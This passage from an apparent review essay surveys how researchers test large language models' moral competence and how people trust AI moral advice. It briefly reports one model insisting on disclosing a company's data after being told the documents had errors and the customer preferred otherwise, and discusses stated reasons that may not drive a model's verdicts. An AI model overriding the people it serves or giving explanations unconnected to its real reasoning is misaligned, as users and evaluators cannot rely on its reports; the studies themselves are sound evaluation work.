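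The human process is also hard to know because people's accounts of it are unreliable. Keswani and colleagues asked participants which of five strategies came closest to their own. Many chose adding up weights but couldn't say what the weights were, and their comments on actual patients often described thresholds and priorities instead. Many also confused how they decided with the policy they would recommend. The researchers acknowledge that interviews can't reveal considerations participants never mentioned.

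Researchers can test a participant's account of how she decides by using it to predict her later choices. If "years of life first, then dependents" predicts her next 50 choices better than a fitted formula does, there is some reason to trust the account. Three choices per person were too few for this test.

The 20 participants did not share one process that an AI could copy. A system that counted points would reason as only some of them did. The 2025 paper *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes judging shortcuts by how well they approximate, with limited time and computing power, the principles that people with different values would endorse after fair deliberation. This standard doesn't depend on copying anyone, and a machine with more computing power than a person might meet it better with different shortcuts.

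The claim that an AI must reach its answers as people do is therefore too strong. Copying parts of the human process may still improve predictions, but someone has to decide which parts are worth copying. One participant gave two dependents no more weight than one because she thought the suffering would be enormous either way, which is a reason for an AI to keep her threshold. If someone else did the same only to make a hard choice easier, an AI might do better to count the dependents.

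## Can tests show that an answer rests on the right reasons?

An AI does not have to reach its answers as people do, but an adviser that relies on bad reasons, as System B does with its party words, will eventually give bad advice. In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. Moral competence requires a model to give appropriate answers because of the considerations that matter. They argue that showing a model is competent would probably be the best evidence that it will behave well at scale.

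### The roadmap

LLMs learn from text that includes most well-known moral puzzles and commentary on them, so a model can imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, as Libert and colleagues explain. According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap proposes writing questions that a model has not seen and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on familiar text might mistake this case for ordinary incest.

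Haas and colleagues also want testers to repeat each question in different words and formats. They cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list.

Most moral questions involve several considerations, and their importance depends on the context. Haas and colleagues therefore propose test questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and others not. A tester can swap one part at a time and see whether the answer changes when it should.

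They see no technical solution to pluralism, the variation in moral norms between cultures and areas of life. They suggest that developing separate tests for different cultures may take a global initiative. May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, but that future ones might be.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose a tester asks an LLM 100 times whether the husband's lie is wrong, since its answers may vary, and it answers "wrong" ten times. In one new version of the case, she adds that his wife has asked him never to throw her a surprise party. In another, she leaves out the request and moves the party from Monday to Tuesday. She then calculates two differences:

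R = P(wrong | request) − P(wrong | original),

I = P(wrong | Tuesday) − P(wrong | original).

R should be large, because the wife's wishes matter, and I should be close to zero. Four invented results show how she might interpret the answers:

| "Wrong" after the request | "Wrong" after the change of day | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 12 | The model responds to the request and ignores the day |
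| 12 | 11 | The model ignores the request, as System B would |
| 75 | 60 | The model may be reacting to any change in the text |
| 12 | 60 | The model responds to the day and ignores the request |

With 100 answers to each version, a difference of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance, so the two extra "wrong" answers for Tuesday are not good evidence of a real difference.

Even the best of these results has a rival explanation, which is that the model might answer "wrong" whenever "never" appears near "surprise". To rule this out, the tester could write that the wife has asked her husband never to surprise her with a pet again. This request uses almost the same words but has little to do with birthday parties. In the version with the original request, the tester could also add that the wife has since changed her mind and would love a party. If the verdict returns to "not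 wrong", the model is probably responding to what the wife wants, because a simple rule about words is unlikely to get all of these versions right.

### Rewording and distraction

Many models fail the easier half of this test, which is to ignore irrelevant details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg measured how often trivial changes altered models' choices in dilemmas about self-driving cars. When they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B changed 53% of its answers, Mistral 7B changed 38%, Llama 3 8B changed 36% and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B changed 20%.

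When the contents of the two options were swapped, Llama 3.1 70B changed 19% of its answers and Mistral 7B changed 78%. A model answering at random would change only about half, so Mistral must have been choosing mainly by position.

If the order of the options is unbalanced, this kind of bias can look like a moral preference. In the dilemmas that Oh and Demberg took from an earlier study, the option that saved the larger group came first about three-quarters of the time, so a model that always chose the first option would appear to favour saving more lives. With the new labels, Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" when it gave a valid answer, and the standard analysis attributed to it nearly the opposite of its earlier preferences.

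After Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, some larger models, such as GPT-4, still showed fairly consistent preferences. Models also answered accurately across different wordings when the question involved no conflict of values. Similarly, people's answers in the kidney studies were almost perfectly stable on easy choices and less stable on hard ones. But 20% is a high rate of change for a model when only the labels are new.

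Irrelevant content can have a similar effect. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted LLMs' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. For example, the husband might mention that his dog died last week, which doesn't make his lie any better or worse.

### Tests that need no human answers

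A tester can know that a new label shouldn't change the verdict on the husband's lie, even without asking people to judge it. Some researchers have built whole tests from requirements like this, which apply whatever moral views a system has.

One requirement is that moral preferences be transitive. If a model judges lying worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise worse than arriving late, it should judge lying worse than arriving late. If it doesn't, no ranking of the three acts fits its choices, so it can't have been choosing by how wrong it considered each act.

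In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired single-sentence descriptions of seven types of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and had each model choose the worse one in all 21 possible pairs. They did this at six levels of severity and with the sentences in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

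An AI might choose the same act only 70% of the time, so the researchers used three definitions of transitivity that allow for some variation. The weak utility model requires that there be some ranking the AI follows at least half the time in every pair. The high certainty model raises this threshold to 90%. The general random utility model allows the AI to switch between several rankings, as long as each is transitive.

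Suppose a model judges x worse than y 90% of the time, y worse than z 90% of the time, and x worse than z 60% of the time. These choices satisfy the weak utility model, because the ranking x, y, z wins every pair, but the 60% is too low for the high certainty model. The general random utility model requires that

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1,

where P(x, y) is the probability of judging x worse than y. If 90% of the rankings put x above y and 90% put y above z, at least 80% must do both, and all of those also put x above z. The model chose x over z only 60% of the time, so switching between rankings can't explain its choices.

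Of the 60 sets, 60% satisfied the weak utility model, 13% satisfied the high certainty model and 22% satisfied the general random utility model. Reversing the order of the two sentences changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with the sentences in one order and as the second least bad with them reversed.

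Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each AI model's choices across all 12 sets, four of the five satisfied both the weak and the general random utility models. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people had in an earlier experiment. Yet for three of them, including GPT-5.2, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A researcher who saw only the averages would have wrongly concluded that these three ordered values as most people do.

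The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning because they needed the probabilities of the first word of each answer. Models that reason before answering might do better. Passing the test would also prove little, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that ranked the sentences alphabetically would be perfectly transitive.

Libert and colleagues propose four conditions for agents that act on someone's behalf:

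- Stability: rewording a case should not change how often the agent takes a given action.
- Monotonicity: as one factor, such as the possible harm, steadily increases, the agent may change its mind but should not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the agent should not act half the time and refrain the other half in identical situations.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the agent should choose it.

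The researchers calculate monotonicity, leaving aside a correction for chance, as N/T, where N is the difference between the first and last rates of action and T is the total of all the changes in between. Suppose that, as the price rises, an agent recommends an upgrade to a confused elderly customer 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and finally 10% of the time. N and T are both 80 points, so the score is 1. If the rates are 90%, 30%, 70%, 20% and 10%, N is still 80 but T is 160, so the score is 0.5. Decisiveness is

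D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p),

where p is the rate of action at each level. It is 0 for an agent that always splits evenly and 1 for an agent that always does the same thing at a given level.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models on the chemical leak, the upgrade and a case about disclosing a financial company's data policy. They worded each case five ways without changing any relevant fact or number. For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one case changed the rate of action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall scores, which combine the four conditions, ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Success in one case did not predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

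These scores don't depend on which moral view a model takes. In the data policy case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 usually withheld them, yet both scored about 0.8. Claude lost marks because it still insisted on disclosure after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer said he would rather read the policy online.

The same neutrality lets a rigid system do well. Several models scored highly on the chemical leak case by consistently doing what the engineer wanted, whether the leak was contained or threatened a school. Libert and colleagues worry that training models to satisfy the four conditions might produce rigid rule-followers. They recommend the conditions as a minimum for evaluating systems, not as a goal for training them. Three cases are too few to rank the models, and without a human baseline, the test can't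 show whether people would do better.

### Who decides what is relevant?

Punctuation and option labels are irrelevant on any moral view, but a tester who classifies other features as relevant or irrelevant has to favour some moral views over others. Suppose a theory holds that one must never assert what one believes to be false. The husband's lie is then wrong whether or not his wife likes surprises, and a model that followed the theory would answer "wrong" to every version of the case. R would be zero, and the tester would conclude that the model had missed a morally important difference, even though it had applied its principle perfectly.

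Even the day of the week can matter. A man who moved his wife's party to a Tuesday would be thoughtless if that day were the anniversary of her father's death. A detail's relevance depends on the rest of the story, so a tester can't keep a fixed list of irrelevant features.

Kierans and colleagues point out that a test can cover only the features its designers thought of. Some researchers have used LLMs to suggest features by comparing several versions of a scenario. Kierans and colleagues say this works in controlled settings but does not generalize to new situations. They hope clearer formal statements of moral theories will help, since many theories specify which features matter. But the theories conflict, so someone still has to choose between them or test each separately.

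Testers could instead treat whatever changes most people's answers as morally relevant, but the order of the cases also changes people's answers, and hardly anyone thinks order is morally relevant. It is less clear whether physical contact is relevant. People judge pushing the man off the footbridge more harshly partly because it involves touching him, but that doesn't settle whether touching him makes the act worse or only makes it feel worse.

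A tester can reduce the problem by passing or failing a model only on features that almost everyone agrees about, such as the labels and, for most people, the wife's request. For disputed features, she can report which way the model's answers moved without calling the change right or wrong.

### Finding what matters in a messy story

In a variation test, the tester has already picked out the features that matter, but a real adviser has to find them. Kilov and colleagues compare a system that only predicts people's verdicts with one that predicts how people answer maths questions, including the common mistake of thinking that division always makes a number smaller. The second system could predict people's answers perfectly without being any good at maths.

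They therefore divide moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, deciding how important each one is, explaining why it matters, combining these reasons into a verdict, and noticing what further information would help. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and 22 members of the public answered questions about each skill for 12 short scenarios from earlier research. The researchers chose the best human answer to each scenario, and then 590 other people read pairs of answers and said which was better on each skill.

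No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any skill, and four did significantly better at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead, but it was modest. Its score of 0.33 means that its answer would win about 58% of comparisons with human answers under the Bradley–Terry model, which the kidney researchers also used.

Kilov and colleagues suspected that the published scenarios had made the task too easy. Such scenarios usually leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a clear choice. For example, one might read, "A man lies to his wife to hide her surprise party. Is this wrong?" A real message from the husband might describe the traffic, his boss's new car and the price of the cake, and mention only in passing that his wife left her sister's surprise party in tears.

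For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios without the loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They recruited professional philosophers to answer the scenarios too, and 586 people compared the answers. This time, three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. By the same calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win 41% of comparisons with the human answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3 47%. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did not differ significantly from the public. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a verdict, and Gemini was better at noticing missing information. The philosophers did no better than the public on any skill.

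Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy scenarios make models look more morally competent than they are. This is plausible, but the scenarios in the second experiment were new as well as messy. The models may have lost their lead because they could no longer draw on remembered cases, rather than because the extra details distracted them. The two experiments also used different people for the human answers and mostly different judges, and 73% of the judges in the second experiment lived in the UK. A cleaner experiment would give the same models a tidy and a messy version of each new scenario.

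The judges were members of the public too, so the experiment measures which features ordinary readers think an answer should mention. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the models' writing style may have influenced the judges.

### Scoring the reasoning

Paying hundreds of people to compare answers is slow. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote scoring lists in advance so that a machine could mark the answers. The lists contain 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The AI advises a person in about 59% of the dilemmas and acts on its own in the rest.

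Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something a good answer must avoid, to +3, for something critically important. A list for the surprise party might include considering whether the wife likes surprises (+3), weighing honesty against her enjoyment (+2), planning when to tell her the truth (+2), and suggesting that the husband blame her if she gets suspicious (−3). The score is, in effect, the share of the total weight that an answer handles correctly. An answer that meets the first two criteria, misses the third and avoids the fourth gets (3 + 2 + 3) / 10, or 80 out of 100.

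Because the criteria concern reasoning, an answer can score well whichever option it recommends. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had one group of experts write good analyses of 30 dilemmas and another group write good analyses that reached the opposite conclusions. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, did not differ significantly. Both groups fell far short of a perfect score, perhaps because the experts wrote only about 500 words on each dilemma and did not have room for everything on the list.

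An LLM, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with an expert's on 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria. They grouped the pairs by the model that wrote the answer and by the AI's role, and the lowest F1 score for any group was 76 out of 100. That is good enough for comparing averages over many dilemmas, but GPT-oss-120b makes a fair number of mistakes on individual criteria.

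*MoReBench*, a summary of the results by Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), reports that models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those about combining different considerations logically. In one dilemma, students rely too much on an AI chess tutor, but less help might hurt them in a coming tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that the tutor might be hindering real learning, then ignored this when forming its answer. GPT-5-mini weighed the two concerns against each other and suggested adjusting how much help the tutor gave.

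High scores in mathematics and programming did not predict high scores on MoReBench, and the largest models did not consistently outscore medium-sized ones from the same family. One possible explanation is that moral reasoning is a separate skill. Handoko and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so it can't be scored.

Kierans and colleagues argue that one version of the score rewards models for meeting the criteria briefly while revealing little of their reasoning. This version corrects for length, because long answers have more chances to meet criteria. It multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides by the average number of characters in its answers. A model that averages 80 with 2,000-character answers drops to 40, while one that averages 60 with 1,000-character answers stays at 60.

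Their other objection also applies to the uncorrected score. An answer can mention a consideration without using it, or use it without saying so. The husband's adviser might write "your wife's feelings are important" and then ignore them. About a quarter of the criteria test whether an answer combines considerations logically, which partly answers this objection. But Kierans and colleagues add that the lists don't specify how each moral theory should apply to a case, so a low score can't show whether a model misunderstood a principle or misapplied it.

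### The dispute over the scores

Seth Lazar co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*, which reached a pessimistic result about messy scenarios. He and Menghang Zhu have since argued that MoReBench makes LLMs look worse than they are. The experts listed everything a good analysis should cover, but the models were asked to answer the question. A sensible answer to the husband might leave out a dozen minor considerations that belong on a complete list.

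Zhu and Lazar therefore had models do the experts' task and write their own scoring lists for 100 dilemmas. GPT-oss-120b then judged how much of the experts' lists the models' lists contained. The percentages below take the weights into account.

| Model | Score of the model's open answers | Expert list covered by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
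| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The models could evidently name many considerations that they left out of their answers. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models listed and 2,542 that only the experts listed. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as presenting both sides fairly. On consequences, harms and benefits, the models and experts were almost level. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the extra points may not count as moral considerations.

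The results for small models cast doubt on what the lists measure. Llama 3.2 3B, with only about three billion adjustable values, covered 81% of the experts' lists, and the somewhat larger Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task. It's also possible that stock phrases, such as "considers everyone affected" and "respects autonomy", match much of any expert's list, or that the judge is too generous. Chiu and colleagues checked how well the judge marks answers, which is a different task from comparing two lists.

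A simple control would be to compare the experts' list for one dilemma with a model's list for another. If that mismatched list covered 60% of the experts' points, 81% would be much less impressive.

Zhu and Lazar's other argument is about the experts' wording. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe something most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

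Some of the original criteria seem unfair. One required something to be both "suitable and humane", so an answer that addressed only one of these would get no credit. But making criteria more general also makes them easier to meet. Suppose an expert wrote, "Explains why the wife's dislike of surprises outweighs the guests' enjoyment," and an LLM changed this to "Considers the wife's dislike of surprises." An answer that mentioned her dislike and then ignored it would fail the original and pass the new version, although weighing the two was the point of the original criterion. The instructions also require criteria to be specific to the dilemma, which limits how general they can be.

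LLMs found the faults, rewrote the criteria and marked the answers, so a shared preference for general wording could have affected every step. Zhu and Lazar compared three LLMs as checkers and used GPT-5.4 because it was the strictest, but all three rated the experts' lists worst. A panel of philosophers who didn't know which criteria were original could settle whether the new ones were better or only easier.

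The new wording doesn't help tell models apart either. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 69.7 before the change and 89.0 after, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.2 and 89.9. Either a small model can analyse these dilemmas about as well as a much larger one, or the scoring doesn't measure what makes the larger one better.

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that a score of 70 is not evidence of poor moral reasoning, and the experts' own scores on the 30 dilemmas support them. They have weaker evidence that the models reason well. They concede that they would need a different kind of test to judge whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given before it, and that their results don't settle whether models reach their verdicts for the right reasons.

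### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An LLM's justification could contain every point on an expert's list and still have played no part in its verdict. In Oh and Demberg's label experiment, changing the labels altered one in five of Llama 3.1 70B's choices. The experiment required one-word answers, but if the model had explained its choices, it would presumably have talked about lives and traffic laws, not about the letters A and B. Where the labels changed the choice, that explanation would have left out something that decided the outcome.

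LLMs' stated values can also be a poor guide to their judgements. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which these values did not predict the models' later verdicts.

A tester can check a stated reason by changing the case so that the reason is false. If the LLM says the lie is fine because the wife will enjoy the party, the tester can add that she won't. If the verdict stays the same, her enjoyment was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. If the verdict changes, the model responds to her enjoyment, though other things may influence it too.

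Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. An LLM produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning can affect the verdict. Wasson and colleagues cite findings that LLMs reach different conclusions when they can elaborate first. To see whether a step matters, a researcher could stop the model partway through its reasoning, change "she will enjoy it" to "she will hate it", and let it continue. If the model still approves of the lie, that step had little effect on its answer.

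This works only if the researcher can see and edit the actual reasoning. Chiu and colleagues note that companies with closed models usually release generated summaries of it instead. They graded these summaries as a kind of self-report, which they considered the next best option. Handoko and colleagues warn that a summary can hide illogical steps. A summary may therefore score well even if the model reasoned badly.

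Researchers can also look inside a model. The patterns of internal activity for care, fairness and other concerns mentioned earlier may not affect its answers, so changing those patterns would give stronger evidence than finding them. If researchers suppressed the pattern for care and the model stopped objecting to a party that would upset the wife, the pattern would have contributed to its verdict. They would still need to check that the pattern represented harm and not just words that often appear in descriptions of harm.

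This approach assumes that there is a moral reason inside the model to find. Libert and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the instability they observed, both compatible with their data. A model may have a consistent policy that incidental details of wording partly hide, in which case better training might bring it out. Or its verdicts may depend entirely on the wording, with no underlying policy.

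## How does trust change when people learn that an adviser is an AI and how it works?

The husband who asks an LLM about his lie has to decide how far to rely on its answer without being able to ask the question a hundred times in different words or study the LLM's internal activity. He can read the answer, he usually knows that an AI wrote it, and he may know something about how that AI works.

Source disclosure means telling people that an answer came from an AI. Mechanism disclosure means telling them how developers trained the AI, who built it or what principle it uses to decide. Suppose the husband's sister reads the advice to put his wife off until Saturday and finds it sensible. If she then discovers that a chatbot wrote it, she learns what kind of adviser it is, but nothing about this chatbot in particular. If she discovers that its developers trained it on ratings from people who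 liked hearing that they were right, she has a specific reason to suspect that its advice was too favourable to her brother.

### Stated trust, followed advice and warranted trust

Researchers measure trust either by asking people how trustworthy an adviser is or by checking whether people's judgements move towards its advice. These measures can disagree. For example, someone may say that they would never take moral advice from a machine but still change their judgement after reading its advice.

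Neither measure shows whether trust is warranted, meaning that it rises and falls with how reliable the adviser is. A simple way to measure this would be

W = P(follow | sound advice) − P(follow | unsound advice).

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's advice is sound. One user follows 80% of the sound advice and 30% of the unsound advice. Overall, she follows 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%, and her W is 0.5. Another user follows 70% of each kind, so he also follows 70% overall, but his W is 0, the same as for someone who follows everything or nothing. So if a label makes people follow less advice, that doesn't show whether they have become better at telling sound advice from unsound advice.

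To calculate W, researchers have to know which advice is sound, and people often disagree about that in moral cases. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using advice that is plainly absurd, or by giving people information that ought to change their trust and checking whether it does.

### Reactions to the label

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people were averse to machines making moral decisions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) links this aversion to a belief that AI lacks inner experience. But letting a machine decide is different from reading its advice and deciding for oneself.

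*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, compares people's reactions to the idea of an AI adviser with their reactions to its advice. The researchers began with the blind comparison between GPT-4 and Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column. Of their 187 raters, those who scored replies one at a time rated the two only 0.11 points apart on a seven-point scale. Those who chose between the replies picked GPT-4's 57% of the time, but in separate analyses of each group, only the people recruited online showed a clear preference for it.

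For the main experiment, the researchers divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five dilemmas from the column.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both replies, with their sources | Which reply was more useful | 46.8% |
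| The dilemma and both replies, without their sources | Which reply was more useful | 53.7% |

Among people who read both replies, disclosing the sources shifted choices by 6.9 percentage points (p = 0.005). Because the researchers assigned the labels, this shift can't be due to people guessing that a machine wrote the answers they disliked. Such guessing may partly explain why people in Garcia and colleagues' experiment agreed less with answers they thought came from an AI.

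The larger difference, between choosing an adviser in the abstract and choosing between labelled replies, is 19.4 points. The question also changed between the two choices, so the difference may not mean that people gave up their aversion once they saw how good the advice was. Someone might prefer to consult a human expert and still find an AI's reply more useful than a human's in a particular case. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arose because they departed from the wording they had registered in advance.

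In four of the 20 dilemmas, however, participants chose the AI less often after reading the replies. These dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, were less emotional than most. In them, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. This suggests that participants were responding partly to the content of the advice, not only getting used to the idea of an AI adviser.

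Participants also rated each reply from 1 to 7. In the researchers' model of these ratings, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.90 with the label and 5.05 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Appiah's advice averaged 5.18 with the label and 4.94 without it. More than half of the shift therefore came from higher ratings for Appiah rather than from lower ratings for GPT-4. Some of the apparent aversion to AI may be respect for a newspaper's ethicist. Researchers could test this by adding a label such as "a reader of the column". If people rated that reader's advice no higher than the AI's, the preference would be for expertise rather than for humans.

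### Distrusting the adviser and taking the advice

The adviser's label has less effect on whether people follow the advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that the adviser was ChatGPT and others that it was Frederick Shields, a fictitious philosopher with a PhD. The advice was either altruistic (keep the promise) or selfish (take the extra money).

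Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50, for the selfish option, to 50, for the altruistic one. The direction of the advice changed their answers by about 13 points, while its supposed source had no clear effect. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). They also rated him as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

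The label may still influence whether people follow advice. The estimated difference between the effects of the two advisers' advice was 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other. An experiment of this size might have missed a large difference in persuasiveness in favour of either the human or the AI.

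Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl had found something similar in 2023, using ChatGPT's inconsistent advice about the train cases. As Myers and Everett describe the experiment, participants read advice from ChatGPT and were told that it came either from ChatGPT or from a human adviser. Their views on whether to push the man off the footbridge depended on which option the advice favoured, whichever source the researchers named.

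People can also follow a machine they know well while doubting its morals. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked with an assistant during a three-month course. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21, and it helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. Afterwards, the cadets considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians would mean the deaths of about six million soldiers, while saving all the soldiers would mean the deaths of about four million civilians.

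After the cadets had chosen, their assistant gave them a written recommendation to minimise total deaths. This led 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant (48.8%) and 10 of the 21 with a human one (47.6%) to change their answers. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so.

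In their comments, several cadets questioned the robot's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Hardly any said they were simply doing what the assistant had told them. The cadets with a human adviser also sometimes disagreed with him, and one called him an idiot, but none questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

The similar percentages are weak evidence that robots and humans are equally persuasive, because with groups this small the true difference could be about 25 points either way. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds merely because the researchers asked again. Moving a marker on a scale is closer to following advice than rating an adviser is, but nobody in these experiments had to act on an answer and face the consequences, as the man with the laptop would with his uncle.

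### Deferring and being persuaded

People can move towards a chatbot's verdict without trusting the chatbot. Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser, which means believing something because the adviser said it, from being persuaded by the adviser's reasons. The LLM's reliability matters little if its answer reminds the husband that his wife hates surprises and he then sees for himself that the party is a bad idea, but it matters a great deal if he cancels the party on the LLM's advice alone.

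To find out which was happening, they ran an experiment with 490 people, who judged a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car before talking to a chatbot called AdviceAI. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to be either very useful or useless. A participant who asked the useless version how to deal with lazy teammates might read that the team needed daily interpretive dance and more potted plants. Participants then saw AdviceAI's advice on the dilemma they had already judged. This advice was sensible and the same in both groups.

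Participants rated the quality of the chatbot's advice at −33.4 after two useless answers and 38.0 after two useful ones, on a scale from −50 to 50. But the earlier answers made no detectable difference to how far the later advice moved their judgements, which changed by 18.5 points on average. After reading the advice on the dilemma, those who had received useless answers raised their rating of the chatbot to 0.6, so a single sensible answer seems to have repaired much of the damage to its reputation.

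In another experiment, Landes and colleagues found that recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive. This suggests that participants were not weighing the reasons for themselves. Following the advice would have been defensible if they had been, since even a foolish adviser can correctly point out that an act would break a promise. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to an LLM one answer at a time, and defer if nothing in the answer looks wrong.

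That habit gives some protection against answers like the one about interpretive dance, but much less against System B, whose answer about the wife who hates surprises is short, polite and wrong. A record of bad answers should make people check the next answer more carefully, but in this experiment it apparently didn't make them less willing to follow it.

### Learning how the adviser decides

Facts about how an adviser works can be more direct evidence of its reliability than the label "AI". Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported in 2022 that people who played decision-makers in an ethical dilemma trusted an algorithm's advice even after learning facts about its training that should have lowered their trust. If people ignore such facts, their trust is unwarranted even when the advice happens to be good, because they would have trusted a worse adviser just as much.

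People respond to the principle behind a verdict. In one of their 2025 experiments, Myers and Everett described fictional human or AI advisers to 1,008 UK adults. Each adviser recommended either sacrificing one person because this would have better consequences overall, or refusing because killing people is just wrong. Every participant read about two dilemmas. In one, the death was a means of saving others, as when people hiding from soldiers smother a crying baby. In the other, it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from six patients towards one soldier.

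Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones. The label accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust left after allowing for the other factors, and about 6% of the variation in how willing participants were to take the adviser's word on other issues. Participants would also blame a person more for following an AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. The husband might therefore have reason not to mention that his excuse came from an AI, whatever he thinks of it.

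Participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less when the death was a means and more when it was a side effect. This difference could reflect agreement with the verdict, since 70.3% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases but only 42.3% did in the others. After the researchers accounted for agreement, participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of case. There was no clear evidence that this loss of trust was greater for AI advisers than for human ones, so participants seem to have reacted mainly to the utilitarian principle rather than to the adviser being an AI.

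Even so, the penalty may harm AI advisers more than human ones, because people also expect AI to reason in a utilitarian way. In a later experiment from the same project, participants predicted that AI would make more utilitarian decisions than a human would. According to University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people therefore expect AI to make the decisions that lower their trust in it. An LLM that is reluctant to approve acts like the push, as davinci-003 was, might then surprise them.

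Each adviser in the experiment gave a verdict and a principle, and the principles always favoured opposite verdicts. A better test of mechanism disclosure would keep the verdict the same. For example, three advisers could all tell the husband to drop the lie, one because his wife would be hurt, one because lying is wrong, and one because an LLM had learned that people rate this answer highly. If people trusted the last adviser less, they would be reacting to how it decides, because everyone would have heard the same advice.

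Chen and Xie's mine-train experiment suggests that merely reminding people that engineers programmed a machine can lower their approval of what it does. But people who know only this can't judge whether the engineers did their work well. They therefore can't tell whether to trust the machine more, because professionals designed it, or less, because those professionals may have rushed the work.

### Smart, lifelike and kind

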